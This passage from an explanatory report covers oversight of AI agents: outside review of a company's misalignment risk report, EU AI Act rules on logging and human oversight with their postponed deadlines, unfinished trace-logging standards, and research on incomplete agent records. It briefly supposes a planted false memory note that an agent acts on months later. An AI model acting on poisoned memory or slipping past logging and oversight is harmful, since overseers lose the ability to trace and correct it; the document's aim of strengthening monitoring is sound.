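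Developers increasingly have other models do the first reading, although METR's AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Outside reviewers such as METR also depend on what a company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

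### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent at an online shop would probably not be one of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* says that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article gives a detailed minimum only for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces, which must log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. For other systems, it does not mention memory notes, retrieval or messages between agents, so providers have to work out which of these events are relevant.

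The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this for every decision.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, a copy of part of the Act, sets the same minimum for companies that provide these systems. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Six months is too short for an agent with lasting memory. If someone plants a false note in January and the agent first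 acts on it in September, the record of who wrote it may already be gone. A better rule would keep the record of a note's origin for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, remains in use.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

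### Standards for agent traces

The technical standards that should make the logging duty more specific are also unfinished. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and separates changes inside a system, such as changes to its data, from changes in its users or surroundings. An agent's memory store would fit awkwardly into this division, because it is part of the system but outsiders can influence its contents.

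OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what software does, already gives engineers a more detailed format, with shared names for the steps an AI agent takes. TrueFoundry lists model calls, retrieval, memory operations and tool use among the steps covered. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that these conventions were still officially in development and that almost every recent version had changed them. Keeping the text is optional, so two companies could both follow the format and only one be able to show that a note had lost its deadline.

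*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something. At the shop, the developer may have assumed that someone would restore the tests on Friday, and a record of the agent's steps would not show that nobody had been assigned to do it.

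Researchers often lack adequate records too. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies of attacks on agents, all with published code, data or other materials, and found that incomplete records of what the agents did made the results harder to compare and reproduce. Companies will have the same difficulty rerunning a failure unless they test their records beforehand, for example by trying to reconstruct an ordinary decision from last month.
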